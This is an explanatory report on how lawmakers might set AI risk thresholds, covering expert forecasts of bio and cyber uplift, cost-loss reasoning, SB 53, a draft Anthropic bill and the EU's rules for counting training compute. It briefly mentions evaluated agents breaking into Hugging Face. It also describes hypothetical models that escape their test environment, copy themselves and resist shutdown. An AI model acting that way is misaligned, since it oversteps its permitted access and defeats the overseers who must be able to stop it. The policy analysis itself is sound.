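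Most participants thought that no model would match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. A single forecaster's baseline of 0.3% and estimate of 1.5% conditional on such a match are consistent only if the match has at most a 20% chance of happening, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly. A forecaster who stood by both answers would have had to raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% as soon as the o3 result came out.

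It is doubtful that they should have stood by both, because a later experiment went the other way. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half also had language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The models may still have helped a little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* pools the data and estimates a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

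Forecasters expected models to take longer to pass the written test than they did, and overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. An estimate of the risk if a model passes the written test may therefore be too high, at least for the models of mid-2025.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time defined as one that killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The researchers then used something close to Cooke's method, scoring everyone on twelve questions whose answers were by then known and picking out the most accurate fifth. Those 15 people had a median of 0.18%. After seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised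 it. The range narrowed considerably and the median fell to 0.2%.

The forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. This conditional estimate is more useful to a regulator than the 0.3% figure because it ties the risk to a result that a laboratory can produce.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines expert judgement with historical cases. It supposes that AI allows an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that a study of the other steps in an attack also gives worrying results. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, or about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply that an average epidemic would kill around two million people,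 so the expected death toll depends as much on the estimate of severity as on the probability.

### From a test score to a probability

In the cybercrime pilot, Murray and colleagues tried to link a probability directly to a benchmark. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Experts saw five of the puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they assumed it was the hardest puzzle the model could solve and estimated the chance that criminals using the model would create working malware. Without AI, the chance was 25%.

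For the hardest puzzle, the final answers were 70%, 70% and 75% in one discussion group and 38% and 38% in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. The second thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so solving puzzles proves little. Discussion brought the estimates closer within each group but left the two groups far apart. The mean of the five answers is 58% and the median is 70%, but one more expert at 38% would have lowered the median to 54%.

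Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They multiplied the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack to get an expected yearly loss. For ransomware against small businesses, one of the nine, they ran a two-round IDEA study. The study took a lot of labour, because they had to approach 43 experts to recruit nine, and each expert had to give about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons.

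The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert's figure for a world with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. When the team combined the estimates, a few extreme outcomes pulled the average loss so high that more than three-quarters of the simulated losses were smaller. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

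For the other eight attacks, they used a language model playing five different experts. On the ransomware case, where they could compare the model with the human panel, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer simulated panels and again found good agreement on probabilities and poor agreement on counts. One model's estimates differed from those of the first group in the Cybench pilot by 12.8 percentage points on average, though it ranked the tasks in the same order.

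Simulated experts are cheap, but their answers are suspiciously similar. On the existential-risk question, the AI researchers' answers varied five times as much as those of the language models, which clustered around 10%. The models' closer agreement could reflect better judgement, but it may simply result from training on much the same text, so a narrow range from such a panel shouldn't reassure a regulator.

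### The dispute over precision

Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, thinks asking for a single figure is a mistake. In *Keep it complex* (2010), he argues that pressing advisers for one definitive answer hides ignorance and disagreement, and that they should present several answers with the assumptions behind each. The cyber models partly support his objection. Murray and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that had been common in the past and left out those they thought unrealistic. An attack of a kind nobody has seen therefore adds nothing to the total, and widening the ranges on the nine listed attacks would not fix that.

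Replacing the numbers with words also loses information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded numerical forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into the broad categories that verbal terms stand for, and found that this made them less accurate. The loss could be worse for rare disasters. In ordinary speech 0.3% and 1.5% are both "very unlikely", so a committee that received only the words would not learn that the experts thought a test result would multiply the risk by five.

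But the tournament evidence only partly applies here. Geopolitical questions usually resolve within months, so forecasters get feedback and researchers can score them. Forecasts of rare events are harder to score. If one person puts the yearly chance of a terrible epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the first gives a decade without one a 97% probability and the second gives it 86%, so such a decade would barely show which of them was right. Without scores, nobody can show that the difference between 0.3% and 0.4% means anything.

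Forecasting skill seems to help with questions in between. In the laboratory trial, the superforecasters' median predictions were 8% and 16%, while the virologists, who knew far more about the work, predicted 30% and 40%. This was a single trial with small groups. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on modelling AI risk were more doubtful about technical questions, and left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability helps with a particular step in a cyberattack.

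Superforecasters and subject experts give very different estimates on the most extreme questions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a tournament in which superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8% and biorisk experts put it at 3%. Their median estimates for human extinction from the same cause were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference.

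Stirling's critics and supporters could both accept publishing every estimate with its reasons, as the Cybench pilot did. The experts in that pilot split into two groups over whether skill at isolated puzzles carries over to real attacks. Averaging their answers hides that disagreement, and asking more experts would mostly change the relative size of the groups. An experiment in which people attempt a realistic attack with a model's help could show which group was closer to the truth.

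## Choosing the cut-off from risk, cost and margin of safety

If an expert panel puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year, a legislature still needs more information to decide how to respond. At that probability, it may be worth requiring a report but not banning release. The choice also depends on what each measure costs, how large the loss would be and how much of the risk the measure removes.

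### The cost-loss rule

Call the yearly probability of the harm p, the loss if it happens L, and the yearly cost of the duty C. Without the duty, the expected loss is p × L a year. Suppose the duty removes a share e of that risk, so that e = 1 would mean it prevents the harm altogether. It then saves e × p × L a year on average, and it is worth having if that exceeds C. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the rule:

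impose the duty if p > C / (e × L)

A fruit grower does the same sum when deciding whether the chance of frost justifies paying for heaters.

Suppose a duty costs $10 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a $10 billion disaster. The required probability is $10 million divided by $2 billion, or 0.5%. If the duty removes only a tenth of the risk, the required probability doubles to 1%.

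The four experts from the previous section put the yearly chance at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, which gives a mean of 1.6% and a median of 0.65%. Both exceed the 0.5% cut-off, so the regulator should impose the duty whichever average it uses. With the 1% cut-off, it should impose the duty only if it uses the mean. Whether a safeguard removes a tenth or a fifth of the risk therefore matters as much as whether the risk is 0.5% or 1%.

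C has to include the costs of every company the law covers. If lawmakers can't tell one dangerous developer from 19 harmless ones, and all 20 pay $10 million, C is $200 million. The required probability then rises from 0.5% to 10%, so covering too many companies can make a duty unjustified even when the danger is real.

The rule also shows how much margin of safety to allow. In the earlier example, a $10 million duty removes a fifth of the risk. If the true probability is 0.1%, the duty saves $2 million a year, so imposing it loses $8 million net. If the true probability is 5%, the duty would save $100 million, so not imposing it loses $90 million net. A regulator who can't tell which figure is right should impose the duty if there is more than about an 8% chance that it is the higher one, even though the lower one is probably right. At an 8% chance, the average probability is about 0.5%,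 which is where the duty's savings equal its cost, so the rule already includes this caution. Using the panel's highest estimate as well would count the caution twice.

A statute can't use 0.5% directly, because nobody can look up a model's probability of causing a disaster. The drafter needs a curve that links that probability to something measurable, such as training compute. Suppose experts put the yearly risk at 0.1% for models trained with 10^25 FLOP, 0.3% for 10^26 and 1% for 10^27. If we interpolate between those points on logarithmic axes, the risk reaches 0.5% at about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the duty removes a tenth of the risk instead of a fifth, the threshold risk doubles to 1% and the cut-off rises to 10^27 FLOP. These figures are invented and a real curve would be much less tidy, but any cut-off that claims to be based on risk depends on a curve of this kind.

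### When nobody can undo the harm

The cost-loss rule works best for losses that society can absorb. If AI systems permanently escaped human control, L would have to include everything people might otherwise have had from then on. As L grows, C / (e × L) approaches zero, and the rule eventually justifies any duty, at any cost, for the slightest probability of loss. It would also justify conflicting duties, since someone could claim that blocking a model risks losing a cure forever. One option is to set a separate limit on the probability of irreversible harm and weigh costs only below it, but somebody would have to choose that limit without using the cost-loss rule.

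Irreversibility also makes it more valuable to wait for evidence. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, which would bring benefits worth $150 million but carry a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so publishing now gives a net expected gain of $50 million. If a three-month test costing $20 million would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, testing first raises the net expected gain to $128.5 million, because the developer would still have a 99% chance of collecting the benefits and would avoid the disaster.

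The result reverses if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it early enough to limit the damage to $500 million. The expected loss is then $5 million, and releasing now gives $145 million, more than testing first would.

Whether the delay is justified depends on how good the test is. In the example, the test has to catch at least a fifth of dangerous models, and somebody must judge whether it will before seeing any results. A regulator can also go on waiting indefinitely, because another study is always under way.

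### Decisions without trusted probabilities

Regulators who find all these probabilities too unreliable to use can turn to minimax regret, a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 that doesn't use probabilities. The regulator works out how far each choice would fall short of the best choice in each possible future, then picks the one whose worst shortfall is smallest. In the running example, the worst shortfall is about $2 billion for doing nothing, if the disaster is coming, and $10 million for imposing the duty, if it isn't, so the regulator imposes the duty.

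But minimax regret would also impose a duty costing $900 million, because its worst regret would still be lower than the $1.1 billion regret from doing nothing. With two possible futures, the rule is equivalent to giving the disaster a 50% chance. The panel's median would justify spending only $13 million. The result also depends on which disasters the analyst lists, however far-fetched.

The precautionary principle is vaguer and much better known in law. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a sensible answer to a company that demands proof before it will accept any duty. But it doesn't settle how strict the duty should be, and regulators must still compare costs and risks to decide which measures are "cost-effective".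 Stronger versions require the developer to show that a model is safe. Applied consistently, they would also require the regulator to show that it is safe to withhold a model that might speed up medical research.

In robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation did much to develop, analysts use all the probability estimates instead of choosing one. They test each policy under many combinations of assumptions to find those in which it fails. For example, a regulator might be choosing between the $10 million duty and a delay that costs $500 million and removes 90% of the risk. Across the panel's four estimates, the duty ranges from a net loss of $8 million a year to a net gain of $90 million. The delay has a net loss of at least $50 million under every estimate. A regulator who can tolerate losing $8 million would choose the duty without deciding which expert is right.

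But all those runs used a loss of $10 billion. If the analysts include a $100 billion disaster, the delay pays for itself once the probability passes about 0.56%, and the median expert would support it. So although the analysts avoided choosing a single probability, the range of losses they consider still determines the result.

### Limits on risk in other industries

Regulators of dangerous industries often begin with a risk threshold, a stated limit on the probability of a given harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collect examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to see whether AI could have one too.

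| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | – |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths in one event | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
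| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths in one event | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

Between the two British nuclear limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The decision therefore takes C into account again, but is weighted in favour of safety. The principle comes from a 1974 law on health and safety at work. Critics call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution.

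The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead compares reactor risk with other risks. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. The commission uses these goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new requirements, and much less to decide whether a particular plant may run.

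A single limit doesn't suit accidents of very different sizes. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed drawing a line on a graph of the frequency of radioactive releases against their size. Any accident above the line was unacceptable. Later versions plot the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people against N. If the limit on F falls tenfold whenever N rises tenfold, F × N stays constant along the line. A regulator who regards one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each would draw a steeper line.

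Such a line would be very strict for AI. The British transport limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year. Keeping F × N constant, the limit for 100,000 deaths is 1 in a million a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate of the risk of an epidemic of that size rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is 12,000 times the limit, so the model would fail even if the experts had overestimated its effect a thousandfold.

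The two numbers also rest on very different evidence. Engineers can estimate a reactor's accident risk from records of how often pumps and valves fail. The survey numbers are informed opinion, and no panel of forecasters could show that a model's risk was below 1 in a million.

Other industries don't agree on what is tolerable either. For 1,000 deaths, British transport rules accept a probability a thousand times the one that Swiss rules forbid. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators were an exception. They calculated the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied it to shipping. That method would suit AI poorly, because a scientific discovery made with a model may be worth far more to the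 public than to the company that sold the model.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability

A risk threshold, such as a limit on expected deaths, has the advantage of putting the dangers from AI in hacking and biology on the same scale. Separate capability thresholds for the two might allow very different levels of danger without anyone noticing. Setting the limit in advance also stops a company from deciding, once its model is ready, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate, and with so little data on past incidents, an outsider would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

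Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators and companies should use a risk threshold mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. Their three steps are to decide how much risk is tolerable, map the routes from a model's abilities to the harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit.

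In the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected after their laboratory trial, for example, the median forecaster put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If a government would tolerate an increase of no more than half a percentage point, that trial result would be the capability threshold. A prudent regulator would set the cut-off somewhat lower, with a further margin for error in the test.

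The government would still have to say what baseline the increase in risk is measured against. A developer would prefer a baseline that already includes its competitors' models, because that makes its own contribution look small. If every developer does this, all of them can release dangerous models and each can blame the others. It is also safer to measure the increase in percentage points than in relative terms, because doubling a tiny risk may matter less than raising a large one by a twentieth.

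Even then, Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the decision without determining it. If the estimate passes the limit, a company might have to run more tests or tell its board or the regulator, who could have a veto. Later work supports this caution, since Murray, Quarks and colleagues advised against basing decisions on their own exact estimates of cyberattack losses.

Using a capability threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty, however. If the forecasters were wrong about how a 25% success rate affects the chance of an outbreak, the threshold is wrong by a corresponding amount, and a developer can't detect the error by comparing its test result with the cut-off. The regulator should therefore publish the risk estimate behind each capability threshold and revisit the threshold when the estimate changes. By 2024, many companies were instead asking only whether a capability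 could lead to large-scale harm. This avoids doubtful numbers but ignores how likely the harm is, so it can produce thresholds that are far too strict.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Recent American laws and bills are exact about the size of the harm and vague about its probability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

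- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Harm from information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count.

The law sets a minimum for the loss L in the cost-loss rule but describes the probability p with only two adjectives. A model with a 90% chance of killing 40 people in one incident poses no catastrophic risk under this definition, although the expected toll is 36. A model with a 0.1% chance of killing 60 people has an expected toll of 0.06, but would pose a catastrophic risk if a court considered 0.1% "material". Ten separate incidents with 30 deaths each would also fall outside the definition.

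California can tolerate these oddities because the duties are fairly light. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer unsure what "material" means can err on the side of writing more.

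Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act attaches the same harm figures to a much heavier power. Politico published the draft in October 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed it was circulating the bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above those figures. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. (Whether 10^25 FLOP is the right line for deciding which developers federal rules should cover is a separate dispute.)

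Critics objected to both the figures and the burden of proof. Mother Jones objected that the government could do nothing about AI-powered fraud or a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who reads the draft as requiring Commerce to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. He also reads it as requiring the court to consider the harm to the developer, with no matching instruction on the other side. Calvin thinks this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law, particularly since the draft also appears to prevent states from suspending models.

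Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. He also gave the best reason for a high bar, which is that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse an emergency power to shut down its models. Anthropic has some cause to worry about this. In June 2026, CNA notes, the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

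*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the harm figures came directly from California law and left companies' liability and the government's other powers intact, but he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. He wanted courts to act quickly on blocking in an emergency, as they can over urgent dangers in workplaces, and to apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse of the power. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to rewrite the provisions that override state law and called their wording "not precise enough".

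The appeal to California law is weak, because SB 53 uses the figures to decide what developers must assess and disclose. Mowshowitz's objection to the workplace comparison is stronger. He argues that officials weigh ordinary dangers against benefits, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent. He would take the model down before arguing about it. He adds that the workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

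Under the cost-loss rule, the probability that justifies acting may be far lower than the word "imminent" suggests. Suppose that blocking a model costs $5 billion and removes 90% of the risk of an epidemic that would do $1 trillion in damage. Blocking the model is then justified if the probability of the epidemic is above about 0.56%. A court that read "imminent" in its ordinary sense would surely require a much higher probability, and would also require the danger to be close. A high standard of proof may still be wise if officials are likely to misuse the power to block models, but lawmakers should then count the risk of missing a real catastrophe among its disadvantages.

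### Evidence before the harm

Mowshowitz tests the harm figures against an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that the incident would have triggered nothing under these figures because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. Yet any reasonable person, he says, would want developers to report it. Cimino's statement partly addresses this objection, since he says the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and enters outside systems.

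Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also observes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading laboratories caused damage on that scale. But the blocking power depends on the risk of such harm, so a judge does not have to wait for the damage to happen. A break-in that did little harm can still be good evidence that the next one could do great harm, especially if investigators find that only luck or the choice of target kept the losses down.

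For biological weapons, the most persuasive evidence short of an attack would be a trial like Active Site's in which novices with the model did far better than those without it. Commerce would also need to show that determined users can get past the developer's filters. For cyberattacks, it could show that the model repeatedly gets through realistic copies of the networks that run hospitals or power grids. For loss of control, it could point to a model that left its test environment, copied itself elsewhere and resisted attempts to shut it down.

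This evidence shows what a model can do, but "imminent" also concerns when somebody will do it. The best evidence on timing would be a group that has the model, the materials and the intention, though by then the government should be making arrests as well as petitioning a judge. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of how people use their models, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. The draft's independent evaluators would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. They would see the model and perhaps the company's records, so they could often establish that a model was dangerous but rarely that an attack was near.

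Congress could fix this by defining imminence through facts an evaluator can check. A court might treat a risk as imminent if the model has passed a named capability test, its safeguards have failed at a stated rate, and the developer plans to publish the weights within 30 days. The publication date would make the risk urgent even if no attacker had yet appeared, because nobody could recall the model after that date.

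## Counting training compute and the lines drawn in law

Developers can work out fairly easily how much compute they will need to train their next model, even though they can't know in advance whether a court will call it an imminent danger. Most of the disagreement about training compute is over which computation to include in the total.

### Two ways to count

For a standard language model, developers estimate training compute, C, from the number of parameters, P (the adjustable numbers in the model), and the number of tokens, D (the words and word fragments it trains on):

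C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as many, or about four.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26. An error of 30% in either direction would not change either result.

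The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number used. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both lines. Counting all trillion parameters would wrongly give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

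The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, also accept an estimate based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

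The 50% utilization figure is a guess. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and if the true figure were 35%, the total would fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. But an outsider with a cloud company's billing records can make a hardware estimate without knowing anything about the model's design, whereas the formula based on parameters needs details that many developers keep secret.

The Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer with an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25 and exceeded the legal threshold without knowing it.

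### What belongs in the total

Under the AI Act's preamble, training compute includes pre-training (the large run in which a model acquires its general abilities), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. The European Commission reads this as covering all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it discusses several disputed cases in its guidelines.

**Synthetic data** is training data produced by a model. If the data is private, the developer must count all the compute used to generate it, including the compute spent on data it later discarded. Generation can be most of the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If a developer generates sixteen answers for each one it keeps, using a model of the same size, generation takes 32 operations per parameter for every token kept, and leaving it out would miss 84% of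 the compute. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer need not count the compute used to generate it, because nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public data. A developer near the threshold could apparently lower its total by publishing its data first.

**Reinforcement learning** means having a model attempt problems and adjusting it to favour the attempts that score well. The Commission counts any compute that directly changes the model's parameters, which includes these adjustments. Its list doesn't mention generating the attempts, but they look very much like private synthetic data, so a cautious developer would include that compute. Compute used to train a separate model to score the attempts doesn't count. California's SB 53 explicitly counts the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10^26 threshold, but is much less specific about what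 else counts.

Compute spent on discarded runs mostly doesn't count toward the total. The Commission excludes compute for safety tests and for work, such as exploratory experiments, that improves a model only by teaching researchers something. If a developer abandons a large run and starts again from scratch, the first run presumably doesn't count either. But if the developer restarts from a saved copy, the compute used to produce that copy still counts, because the new model is built from it.

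A merged model's training compute includes the compute used to train all its parts. If a developer trains three models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their parameters, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold even though none of the three was. The rule is different for distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's answers. If a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it to teach a small one, none of that compute counts towards the small model, although the compute used to generate private answers does. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the general rule, since the large model contributes to what the small one can do.

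In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler propose counting only pre-training compute. They reason that the evidence linking compute to performance comes from pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be a burden. They also argued in 2024 that fine-tuning hardly affects the total, since it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That last argument is weaker now because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler accept that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. To allow for this, they suggest lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten, and testing the finished model.

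In a hypothetical case, a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on private synthetic data, 1 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^24 on experiments. Counting only pre-training leaves the model below the EU threshold of 10^25. The Commission's method also counts the synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Adding the experiments would give 1.35 × 10^25.

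### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

The AI Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a heavier set for those with "systemic risk". The Act itself sets the line for the second group at 10^25 FLOP. It gives no figure for the first, so the European Commission supplied one. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

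The Commission got this figure from the Act's preamble, which describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. It looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that their developers had typically used about 10^23 FLOP. Parameter count and training compute match only loosely. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters but took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

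Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of the models the Act was meant to cover. The choice of reference models therefore moved the threshold without any change in anyone's view of the danger.

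The 10^23 FLOP figure is only indicative, and what the model can do takes precedence. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. A weather model is not general-purpose either, since it doesn't produce language or pictures or do a wide range of tasks. The EU therefore excludes many of the models that a compute figure alone would wrongly include. For the 10^23 figure, the Commission counts only compute that directly changes the parameters, so compute used to generate private synthetic data counts towards 10^25 but not towards 10^23.

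A developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total, even after release, because the Commission treats any later work by the developer on the model as part of the same model. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through updates. The developer can contest the systemic-risk label when it notifies the Commission, but the duties apply in the meantime.

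A company that **modifies another company's model** becomes responsible for the result as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training a model further on D₂ tokens takes about 6 × P × D₂ operations, and the original training took 6 × P × D, so the ratio is D₂/D regardless of the model's size. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is equivalent to further training on 5.2 trillion tokens.

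If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10^24. Developers who keep their compute secret therefore make the rule stricter for companies that modify their models. Had Meta kept Llama's figures secret, a company modifying it would have become a provider with about a quarter as much compute as it takes now.

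The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes companies that become providers in this way as exceptional, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently qualify. The bigger weakness is that the test doesn't account for a modification's purpose. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, so a company could make a model much more dangerous and stay far below the one-third threshold. Three companies in a row could also each add 30%, apparently without any of them becoming a provider. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed figure instead. Pistillo and colleagues record that, under its final text, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

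The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, when the rules became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, into compliance.

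The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses and ban apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. They do not change the 10^25 threshold. Mondaq also lists guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, but the year is probably an error, since the Commission issued the guidelines described here on 18 July 2025.

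### The lines in force

Outside the EU, lawmakers have mostly settled on 10^26. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, uses that figure, and so does the decree implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act.

| Instrument | Training compute | Legal effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: the developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
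| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, images or video | Indication that a model is general-purpose: duties on documentation and copyright | In use, not binding |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
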